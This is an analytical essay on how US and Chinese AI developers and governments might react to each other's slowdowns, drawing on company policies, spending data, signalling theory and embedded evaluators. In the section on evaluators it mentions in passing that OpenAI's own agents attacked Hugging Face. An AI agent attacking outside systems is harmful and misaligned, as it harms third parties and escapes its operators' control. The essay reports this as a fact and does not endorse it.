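Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, belongs to a national advisory committee on AI strategy, and once briefed Xi on AI. He said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that hold it back "simply because of one concern or another". He had held similar views since at least February 2025, when he wrote in People's Daily that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition", according to ChinaTalk. He would probably have called development paramount whatever American companies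 had done that week, so his remark is poor evidence of how China responds to them.

Gao did make an exception for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which he would restrict. Much of the discussion in Hong Kong was about AI that builds its own successors, and the exception might well cover it. If so, Gao and Amodei disagree less about which systems are dangerous than the headlines suggested, and Gao's support for limits depends on how dangerous a system is, not on what the Americans do. His support would still matter to Washington, because evidence that a system was dangerous might persuade him even though American restraint would not.

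Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should decide the speed of development. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. Market forces depend on what competitors do. If China followed Gong's advice and American companies stopped releasing models that Chinese companies had to match, China could slow down, or it could speed up to take the American companies' customers. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the panel, was more cautious and warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it.

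The headline that Chinese experts rejected American calls to slow down is accurate for Gao and Gong. But in Faisal's summary, neither considers a limit that binds both countries and that China can verify. Their remarks are modest evidence that China won't slow down in response to voluntary American steps, and weaker evidence about a treaty.

### American refusals as Beijing would read them

A Chinese analyst asking whether US strategy is fixed would begin with the president, who has the authority to commit the country to a negotiation. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also telephoned Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was on stage, and told the audience that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress. The Fortune article reports both remarks, and Trump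 gives no condition in either of them under which he would slow down.

Trump's reasons for refusing to slow down AI suggest different responses to a Chinese slowdown. He said he wanted to keep America's lead over China, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium was impossible without losing the competitive edge to China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). After the September summit, Trump again said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If that is why they refuse, a Chinese slowdown would remove the obstacle, and the United States is more reactive than it sounds. But Trump also dismissed the fear of AI taking over as a "hoax". Someone who sees no danger has little reason to slow down even if China does, and might welcome the chance to get further ahead. Beijing can't tell from speeches which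 reason matters more to him.

The Chinese commentators Qi quotes were less charitable. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, argued that American officials who refuse a moratorium and American companies that ask for a slowdown both want to keep China behind. "No company will actually slow down," he said. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." This is premise 4 applied from the Chinese side, with American companies as the rival whose strategy is fixed. By the end of November, Amodei and Altman had both reported slowing down at their own companies, which is some evidence against Ma's claim. Ma could reply that outsiders can't easily verify those reports and that the delays were short.

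A state-run newspaper chose these commentators, so they may not reflect what China's leaders think in private. But if the leaders share Ma's view, they might take a real American slowdown for a trick and carry on, even if they would gladly match a slowdown they believed in. The response slope therefore depends on what the rival believes about you as well as on what it wants.

### Company policies that state a reaction function

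Companies sometimes write down in advance how they would respond to a rival. In its *Charter* (2018), OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building general AI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Its example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is an explicit reaction function, in which OpenAI would stop competing once the right kind of rival had made enough progress.

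OpenAI's later policy responds to rivals in a less reassuring way. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards it requires before releasing models with dangerous abilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause became more relevant on 1 September 2026, when, as Chen notes, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity.

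The last condition limits how far such clauses can lower safeguards across an industry. Suppose every company adopted OpenAI's wording. The others could lower their safeguards to slightly above those of the least careful company, but that company couldn't use the clause to lower its own, because no competitor's would be weaker. If a reckless developer lowered its safeguards anyway, the clause would still let everyone else lower theirs to just above that new level.

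Anthropic has changed its position more than once. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, it committed to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, it widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", but it would also acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

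In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to stop unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed that it was leading and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In this respect, it resembles the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

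Over those three versions, Anthropic's commitment to safety went from nearly fixed to dependent on its competitors. A rival reading the 2026 version could infer that staying close behind Anthropic makes Anthropic less likely to delay, and that adopting strong safeguards removes one of Anthropic's reasons for weakening its own.

These clauses are better evidence than a speech because they specify a trigger and a response, and employees and journalists can notice if a company departs from them. They are still fairly weak commitments, because each company decides for itself whether the trigger has occurred, words such as "may" and "might" leave it free to do nothing, and it can rewrite the policy. Anyone relying on a clause should check the current version and compare it with the previous one.

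## Reading budgets and physical capacity

Building a data centre costs far more than giving a speech, so a rival's spending is better evidence of what it is doing than its statements are. But a spending total shows only what the rival spends while we move at our current pace, not what it would spend if we slowed down.

### Comparing a budget with the plan it replaced

To detect a response, an analyst needs to know what the rival had planned before our move, what it did afterwards, and how far plans changed somewhere our move didn't reach. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese companies plan to spend 140 on AI next year, the United States slows down, and they end up spending 119, which is 15% below plan. If Chinese carmakers also invested 10% less than planned because the whole economy was weak, the estimated response is only

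$$-15\% - (-10\%) = -5\%$$

A good comparison is hard to find. AI spending in Japan or the Gulf is a poor one because companies there buy American chips and models, so an American slowdown would affect them too. Spending by Chinese carmakers is a safer comparison, unless investors move their money from AI into cars, which would make the response to the slowdown look larger than it was.

Companies often publish the earlier plan themselves. Big American technology companies forecast their capital spending for the year and revise the forecast every quarter. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion between July and October. Microsoft blamed outside suppliers for delivering capacity late, and Meta raised the low end of its range by $5 billion. An observer in Beijing might still have taken Microsoft's cut for the start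 of a slowdown, because the employees' letter and Amodei's essay came out in the same months.

A Chinese case from December 2026 has a clearer trigger. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers after new American restrictions threatened their access to computing power. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and was considering moving up to half, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). The amounts weren't final, and the information came from unnamed sources. If the reports are right, Chinese companies revise their plans quickly when Washington cuts off a supplier, but they might still ignore an American decision to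 train smaller models.

### What the two countries are spending

The $650 billion that Brookings reported for four American companies is out of date. By late October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion that year. *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same range. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

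These totals cover all of the companies' capital spending, some of which has little to do with AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion. The totals also leave out every other American company that builds data centres. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, puts American data-centre investment for the year at around $800 billion.

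For China, Rhodium Group expects 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, double the year before, and $193 billion in 2027. It built these estimates mainly from the forecasts of large cloud and telecoms companies. By these estimates, China's total is about 17% of America's.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 (Rhodium Group) | about $800 billion | $139 billion |
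| Growth in large cloud companies' capital spending, second quarter of 2026 on a year earlier (Jefferies) | 88% | 105% |
| The same, over the latest four quarters (Jefferies) | 76% | 30% |

The growth rates are estimates by the investment bank Jefferies, reported in *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (知叙, 2026) on the Chinese financial site JRJ. Someone could cite the second-quarter rate to show that China is racing, or the full-year rate to show restraint. The Jefferies figures imply that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent about 191 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, while Rhodium Group counted 208 billion.

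The spending that capital budgets leave out can be much larger than a 9% gap. In the second quarter, Tencent recorded 59 billion yuan of capital spending and another 51 billion in AI-related prepayments, which it treats as an operating cost. An analyst who looked only at capital spending would have missed nearly half of the total.

Higher prices can also make a company seem to be speeding up. In May, ByteDance raised its 2026 budget by at least 25% while memory chips were getting more expensive (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). If equipment prices had risen by 20% (an invented figure), a 25% larger budget would have bought only about 4% more equipment.

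Public money is harder to compare. China's corporate total already includes three state-owned telecoms companies. Rhodium Group expects further state investment to go mainly to chips, not to the laboratories that build frontier models. The latest phase of China's main semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) in capital, and the American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories. Both governments spread this money over many years, so neither sum can be added to a single year's corporate spending. Military and intelligence spending on AI is partly secret in both countries.

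### Chips, computing power and electricity

Physical capacity is a more direct measure than money of what a rival can do with AI, but outsiders know less about it. In June 2025, the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported plans that implied about 300,000 of one model alone. Chip counts also have to be adjusted for quality, because it may take several Chinese chips to do the work of one of Nvidia's best.

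Some companies state their plans in gigawatts of electrical power that their data centres can draw. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive now says its 20-gigawatt plan may shrink until the company's own chips are ready. Gigawatts are easier to check than chip counts, since satellites can photograph substations and cooling equipment. But less efficient chips need more electricity for the same work, so two data centres that draw the same power can differ in computing power.

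Electricity is less of a constraint for China, which generates more than twice as much as the United States, though its data centres use less. The International Energy Agency estimated that American data centres used about 45% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024 and Chinese ones about 25%. That gap is much narrower than the gap in AI spending, partly because the figures cover every kind of data centre and predate most of the recent construction.

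Shortages make a rival's response harder to see. Suppose Chinese companies want to spend $180 billion on AI but can get only enough chips to spend $139 billion. If an American slowdown made them want to spend only $150 billion, they would still spend $139 billion, and an analyst would record no response. (The $180 billion and $150 billion figures are invented.) The same shortage would stop China from speeding up to exploit an American slowdown, at least until it had more chips.

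Money may limit Chinese AI companies as much as chips do. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Revenue from Chinese AI laboratories covers less than 8% of this year's infrastructure spending, and Rhodium Group thinks continued expansion probably depends on the stock market. An American slowdown that brought down AI shares around the world could therefore slow Chinese companies even if neither they nor Beijing had chosen to hold back. Spending figures alone would not distinguish this financial dependence from deliberate restraint.

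### What a rival can still change

Some AI spending is very hard to undo. A chip factory takes years to build and has few other uses, and power stations last for decades. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in obligations such as leases that hadn't yet begun, according to Fitzgerald. About 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest went on data centres with useful lives of seven to 40 years. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that Google will have a great deal of computing power in 2028 whatever China does.

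Google decides separately how to use that power. A company can stop a training run in a day and use the same servers to answer customers' questions. It can move researchers from building larger models to testing existing ones within weeks, and let contracts for rented computing time run out within months. Pacing may therefore not require companies to leave any data centres empty.

Money already spent on a data centre affects what its owner will do next. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and would be worth 90 for training frontier models or 80 for serving customers. Nobody who knew this in advance would build it. But once the owner has spent 80, finishing it costs only another 20 and brings a net gain of 70 from training or 60 from serving customers. An agreement to abandon the building would then cost the owner 70, while one that banned only frontier training would cost 10, which the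 owner might accept in return for a similar limit on its rival.

A rival that has already invested heavily in AI is less likely to slow down, though it still could. How much less likely depends on what it would have to give up. If China signed a 20-year power contract, for example, that would be decent evidence that it will keep running data centres but only weak evidence that it would refuse a limit on training.

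### When both budgets rise together

American and Chinese companies both spent more in 2026 than observers had expected in January. The four American companies raised their combined forecast from about $640 billion, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also spent more than expected in the first half. As with military budgets, a shared shock, such as news of what AI can do, could have caused both increases, even though they look like reactions to each other.

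Suppose researchers publish a technique that makes AI much more useful, and three countries each raise their AI budgets by 40% without considering what the others are doing. The figures are invented.

| | United States | China | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget before the breakthrough | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Budget after the breakthrough | 140 | 28 | 7 |

An analyst who compares only the first two countries finds that China added 8 when the United States added 40, and estimates a response slope of 8/40, or 0.2. The analyst would then expect China to cut 8 if the United States cut 40, but China would cut nothing because its true slope is zero.

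The third country's budget rose by the same percentage although that country isn't in the race, which is a warning sign. This check isn't conclusive, because the third country might be copying the United States. A better test would use a change in American spending that the breakthrough didn't cause. For example, if a power shortage held American spending to 110 and China still spent 28, the estimated slope would be zero. But a government that ignored an American power shortage might still respond to deliberate American restraint, because it would expect the shortage to end.

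A shock that affects both countries can also hide a real response. If the United States slowed down just as a breakthrough made AI more profitable, China might hold back in return and still spend more than it did the year before. The right comparison is with what China would have spent after the breakthrough if the United States hadn't slowed down, which nobody can observe directly.

### How the CIA estimated Soviet spending

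During the Cold War, American analysts had to estimate a rival's budget with far less information. Moscow published only one defence figure, which the CIA called "patently false" in *Rubles* (1985), a set of papers for the National Security Council. The figure for 1985 was 19.1 billion rubles, while American analysts estimated that Moscow had actually spent about 78 billion the year before.

The CIA made its own estimate of Soviet military spending by counting Soviet troops, missiles, ships and aircraft and adding up what they would cost in the United States. This gave a rough comparison of the size of the two countries' forces. But because the CIA priced Soviet soldiers at American wages, a pay rise for American troops increased estimated Soviet spending. To estimate how much of a burden defence was on the Soviet economy, the CIA also needed costs in rubles. When it had no Soviet price for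 a weapon, it converted the dollar cost to rubles, often using the prices of similar civilian goods.

In May 1976, the CIA announced that its ruble estimates had been much too low. James Noren, a former CIA economist, gives the old and new figures in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*.

| | Earlier estimate | 1976 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 | 29 billion rubles | 40–50 billion |
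| Spending in 1975 | 34 billion rubles | 55–60 billion |
| Annual growth, 1970–75 | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of the economy | under 8% | 11–13% |

The CIA attributed about 90% of the increase in its estimate to a better understanding of Soviet prices, and only a little to discovering larger programmes. The Soviet Union had roughly the forces the CIA had thought, but had paid far more for them. An analyst who compared the old figure for 1975 with the new one would have seen an apparent jump in spending of more than 60%, though Moscow had done nothing new. Revised figures for Chinese AI spending could create the same illusion, so analysts need to compare estimates made by the same method.

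Some outsiders doubted the CIA's explanation. Business Week's *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977) reported that the breakthrough had come from secret Soviet documents that two intelligence analysts had obtained. It said the estimate for weapons and military construction in 1975 had risen from about 5.5 billion rubles to 21 billion. The CIA said Soviet arms factories were half as efficient as it had believed, but that would only have doubled the estimate. The magazine suspected that the agency had also underestimated the number or quality of Soviet weapons.

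The CIA then made a mistake in the other direction. It went on reporting growth of 4–5% a year until a review in 1982 found that spending on new weapons had been flat since about 1975. Noren writes that senior officials at the agency and in the Defense Department strongly resisted the finding when the CIA published it in 1983, because President Reagan's military build-up was gathering speed.

American policy had assumed that Soviet military spending was growing steadily. Around 1980, a Department of Defense paper described "steady real increases" in Soviet spending and, using CIA estimates, a $240 billion gap in military investment over the 1970s. The department's report for fiscal year 1982 cited "relentless 20-year growth in Soviet military power" and planned American increases for four more years. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Congress that Soviet spending had grown by 5% a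 year for a decade (Kaplan, 1983, *Soviet arms budget stirs debate in US*). When the CIA repeated its lower estimate, Weinberger called the slowdown a temporary aberration (Kaplan, 1985, *CIA study shows 2% rise in Soviet military budget*). American weapons spending grew by 13% a year from 1981 to 1985 (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*).

Weinberger had a reasonable point that Soviet spending remained very high. Between 1976 and 1983, the Soviet Union bought 1,100 intercontinental missiles and more than 15,000 tanks. In this sense, Harold Brown was also right when he said in 1979, "when we cut, they build". But by then Soviet annual spending on weapons had stopped growing, and neither Brown nor the CIA knew it.

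The plateau might even have been a response to American restraint. American defence spending fell by 35% in real terms between 1969 and 1975, and Soviet weapons spending levelled off at the end of that period. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, suggested that Soviet leaders "may have viewed the external threat as manageable". The CIA also considered other explanations, including technical problems, transport bottlenecks and the needs of the civilian economy, though it thought seven years was too long for bottlenecks alone to explain. If Gates was right, American restraint had helped to slow the Soviet build-up, and the United States then responded by speeding up its own. Soviet spending did rise faster from 1985 to 1987, but Noren leaves open how much the American build-up contributed to this.

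The CIA took about seven years to notice the plateau. Analysts should notice a change at Alibaba or Tencent much sooner, because both publish quarterly accounts. ByteDance is private and doesn't have to publish accounts, though its larger budget contributed more than any other company's to this year's Chinese increase.

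## Reading costly signals

Budgets show how fast a rival is moving now. An act that makes sense only for a rival willing to slow down is better evidence of what it would do if we slowed down. A *costly signal* is an act that helps to tell types of rival apart because one type would lose too much by imitating it.

A large sacrifice is evidence that a company is careful only if a company pretending to be careful would lose more by making it, or gain less from it. If every company lost the same amount by holding back a model and gained the same amount from looking careful, either all of them would hold back or none would. The economist Michael Spence set out this condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his basic model, education doesn't make anyone more productive, but employers can still learn from a degree because less able people find it harder to earn one.

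### Paying now, or paying for backing down

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can show that it means a threat. It can sink costs, which means spending money now whatever happens later, for instance by building ships. Or it can tie its hands, so that it loses something only if it backs down. For example, a president who publicly promises to defend an ally loses votes and reputation by breaking the promise. Leaders in Fearon's model do better on average by tying their hands, because they lose nothing extra if they keep their word. But the risk of war is higher, since backing down would do them more harm.

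An AI company that spends $1 billion on outside evaluators sinks a cost. A chief executive who promises those evaluators wide access ties the company's hands, but only to the extent that journalists, employees or regulators will punish the company for breaking the promise. The Chinese government controls the country's press, so it may face less punishment at home for breaking a promise, and foreigners have more reason to ask it to sink a cost instead.

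Fearon was writing about threats, but a costly signal can also show resolve to continue. A government that puts money into chip factories with few other uses gives itself a reason not to stop. China's refusal of American chips, which meant accepting worse ones, may have been such a signal.

### Reassuring a suspicious rival

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, studied the opposite problem of how a state can show that it is safe to cooperate with. In his model, a trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, while an aggressive state would rather exploit it. A state that makes a concession risks being exploited. A trustworthy state will accept some of that risk for the sake of lasting cooperation, but an aggressive state values cooperation less, so it will accept less risk. The concession therefore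 has to be large enough that an aggressive state would not make it, but small enough that a trustworthy state would.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has finished a powerful model and can hold it back from all use. If the United States slows down in return, a China that would follow gains 8, and a fixed China, which would use the time to get ahead, gains 10. Every six weeks of delay costs the follower 2 and the fixed China 7, because a China determined to race loses more by waiting. Let q be the chance, as China sees it, that the United States responds. Either type holds the model back only if

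$$q \times \text{gain} > \text{cost}$$

| Delay | Cost to a follower | Cost to a fixed China | Follower delays if q is above | Fixed China delays if q is above | Who delays if q is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1 | 3.5 | 12.5% | 35% | Both |
| 6 weeks | 2 | 7 | 25% | 70% | Only the follower |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 14 | 50% | Never | Only the follower |
| 48 weeks | 16 | 56 | Never | Never | Neither |

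With q at 60%, a delay of six or twelve weeks separates a China that would follow from one whose strategy is fixed. A three-week delay doesn't, because both would make it, and the absence of a 48-week delay doesn't either, because neither would make one. A China that planned to exploit an opening would have much the same costs as the fixed one, so a delay of six or twelve weeks separates followers from that type too.

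Distrust changes which signals work. If q falls to 40%, the follower will no longer risk twelve weeks but will still risk six. At 20% it will risk only three, but even a three-week signal is then informative because a fixed China wouldn't send it. Below 12.5%, neither type sends any of these signals. President Trump's public refusals to slow down presumably lower q in Beijing, so the absence of a large Chinese gesture in 2026 is only weak evidence that China's strategy is fixed. American silence is just as hard for Beijing to interpret if Washington thinks China would never respond.

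### Signals that governments misread

All this assumes the other side understands the signal. In early October 1950, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed into North Korea. China had also moved large forces to the border, which was expensive. Officials in Washington thought the warning was a bluff, and within weeks Chinese and American soldiers were fighting. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that officials tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe about the other side.

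Suppose a reactive rival makes a costly concession 80% of the time and a fixed rival 10% of the time (invented figures again). Seeing the concession, with its likelihood ratio of 0.125, would lower an analyst's estimate that the rival is fixed from 50% to 11%. If the analyst misreads the rival a quarter of the time, mistaking restraint for a technical problem or the reverse, they will see apparent concessions from 30% of fixed rivals and 65% of reactive ones. The ratio then rises to 0.46, and the estimate falls only to 32%.

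### Acts that would reveal a conditional strategy

Four acts could help to show that an AI developer or a government would hold back if others did.

| Act | Cost to a rival that means to keep racing | Visibility | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting outside inspectors | They may publish what it wants to hide | High if they can publish freely | Pick friendly inspectors, limit whom they meet, censor their findings |
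| Delaying a finished model | Lost sales and a smaller lead | High for a public release, low for use inside the company | Postpone the release but keep using the model internally |
| Opening data centres to verification | No more secret training runs | High to the inspectors, lower to everyone else | Show some sites and train at others |
| Giving up chip purchases | Less computing power for years | Fairly high, through suppliers' accounts | Buy through intermediaries or rent chips abroad |

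*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, describes how to make the first of these acts credible. It asks for evaluators who have no other significant business with the company, control what they write, and can speak privately with staff and directly to the board. It also asks that they have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors and be protected from retaliation if their findings are unflattering. Dropping any of these conditions makes the signal easier to send for a company with something to hide.

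Data centres are harder to open to inspectors because both governments have secrets in them. A follower might refuse foreign inspectors to protect its model weights or military work, so a refusal is weaker evidence of its intentions than an acceptance would be. Better tools could reduce the risk of exposing those secrets. Google DeepMind has piloted "double-blind" tests of AI models inside cryptographically secure environments, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Similar methods might one day let an inspector check what a data centre is doing without seeing the model. But they would also make inspection less risky for a rival that meant to keep racing elsewhere, so inspectors would still need a full count of its data centres.

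Giving up chips is also ambiguous, because a government might do it to slow its AI programme or to create customers for its own chip industry. If orders for domestic chips rise to fill the gap, the second explanation is more likely.

### What the companies did after 12 September

Companies' actions in autumn 2026 offer a partial test. Anthropic's step was to embed outside evaluators in the company whatever its rivals did, and Amodei considered this the key to verifying any later promise about pace.

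According to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. on the American east coast. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads xAI, now part of SpaceX, replied "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct. Musk's reply was the most surprising because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but he gave up nothing by writing it.

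OpenAI's delay of its Astra model looks more like a deed. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported on 14 September that OpenAI had put off the launch the week before to strengthen safeguards. But OpenAI had already announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, eleven days before Amodei published his essay, that the model's cybersecurity abilities required stronger safeguards, so it had its own reason to delay. Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 also came too early to be a reply, since he explained it to Fortune the day before the essay. That decision may not have been very expensive either, since OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors by the end of September, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

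#### Anthropic's evaluators and OpenAI's

OpenAI came closest to matching Anthropic's step. The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with METR to OpenAI's arrangement with its four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms come from the companies and evaluators, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and from NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

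| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | 12 September | 12 September |
| Announcement of the arrangement | 15 October, with access under way | 16 November |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and workspace | Set separately for each assessment, with no access to internal Slack messages |
| Publication | METR publishes, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Varies by assessor; OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

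Anthropic took 33 days and OpenAI took 65. The more important difference is in assessors' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

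The access is still more than a show. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and will be able to sample versions of the model from different stages. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying it can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. That makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a restriction, which is the sort of constraint a pretender would want to avoid. Goodfire's work is a weaker signal because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

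The limits on access also change the likelihood ratio. Consider these invented probabilities for what OpenAI would have done by mid-November:

| Outcome | If OpenAI ignores Anthropic | If OpenAI responds to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No embedded evaluators | 30% | 10% |
| Evaluators with limited access | 60% | 40% |
| Evaluators with employee-level access | 10% | 50% |

Noting only that OpenAI brought in evaluators gives a likelihood ratio of 70/90, or 0.78, which slightly favours a reactive OpenAI. Also noting that their access was limited gives 60/40, or 1.5, which favours a fixed one. The 30% in the first column allows for pressures unrelated to Anthropic. OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an essay that Hassabis published in July had already led Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to discuss a standards body, as Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still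 don't solve*. Altman's same-day pledge is still the better evidence of a response.

#### The other companies

Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia appear not to have embedded any evaluators by early December. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, has sections on independent external testing, but testing a model doesn't show outsiders how the company trains its next one.

All four, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed the White House accord in September. On 3 December the White House published deadlines for it (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.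 There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, which will demand much less of it than giving METR staff desks and laptops.

These steps also look smaller compared with what the companies already allowed. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text the models produce while reasoning. xAI didn't take part, so real access for an auditor would be a bigger change there than at Google.

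None of this shows that a rival slowed down because Anthropic had hired evaluators. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented many products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. This broke no promise, because neither Altman's pledge on access nor the accord limits speed. The slowdowns that Amodei and Altman reported at the end of November are more relevant to pace, and embedded evaluators could help confirm them.

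### Whether the pledges serve the companies that made them

Sceptics think self-interest explains September more simply. Mok thought the replies came so quickly that they "almost seem coordinated", and warned against overlooking the companies' competitive, financial and political interests. A slowdown that applied to everyone would protect whoever was ahead. Outside evaluation is expensive, and established companies can afford it more easily than newcomers. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's step, which would impose the expense on its competitors too.

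The sums support the sceptics. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock-market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A billion dollars is at most 0.05% of that. If looking safe raised the valuation by 0.1%, the spending would pay for itself, so a company that did not intend to slow down might make the same investment.

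Critics have also questioned Anthropic's choice of evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

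A pledge that benefits the company making it can still be informative if a company planning to break it would lose by making it. Anthropic could revoke METR's access, but METR could then tell the public, which would draw attention to whatever Anthropic wanted to hide. In Fearon's terms, Anthropic's hands stay tied as long as revoking access would hurt the company. Gyges' point about social ties is harder to answer, because sympathetic evaluators might not report a problem.

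METR's record since then is somewhat reassuring. In November it published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. According to NPR, the report caused concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds its own successors, and some people in the field called for new regulation. A company that wanted evaluators only for publicity would probably not have wanted that report. But this is one case, and the finding was less awkward for Anthropic than evidence of a broken promise would have been, because Anthropic had warned about the same danger.

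Self-interest is also a reason to discount opposition to a slowdown. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia spoke against a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay. Companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips if they slowed down, so Huang might have objected whatever he thought of the danger.

Even a sincere commitment by Anthropic is a weak signal to Beijing. METR is an American organisation, and Anthropic can't bind its competitors or Washington. If Washington let Chinese or neutral inspectors count the chips in a large American data centre, Beijing would learn much more about American strategy. China could make the same offer in return, and each government would then have to decide how much secrecy it was willing to give up.

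## How rivals answered past concessions

Washington and Beijing haven't yet exchanged large offers of restraint on AI, but governments have made such offers on weapons. A *concession* is a restraint or benefit that one side gives its rival before getting anything in return. For each concession, an analyst should record what the first side gave up, whether the rival could check it, and what else was happening at the time. The analyst should also record what the rival did, how long it took, and what it had planned to do anyway. The rival's earlier plans are usually the hardest to establish, because they often stay in closed archives for decades.

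### Osgood's graduated steps

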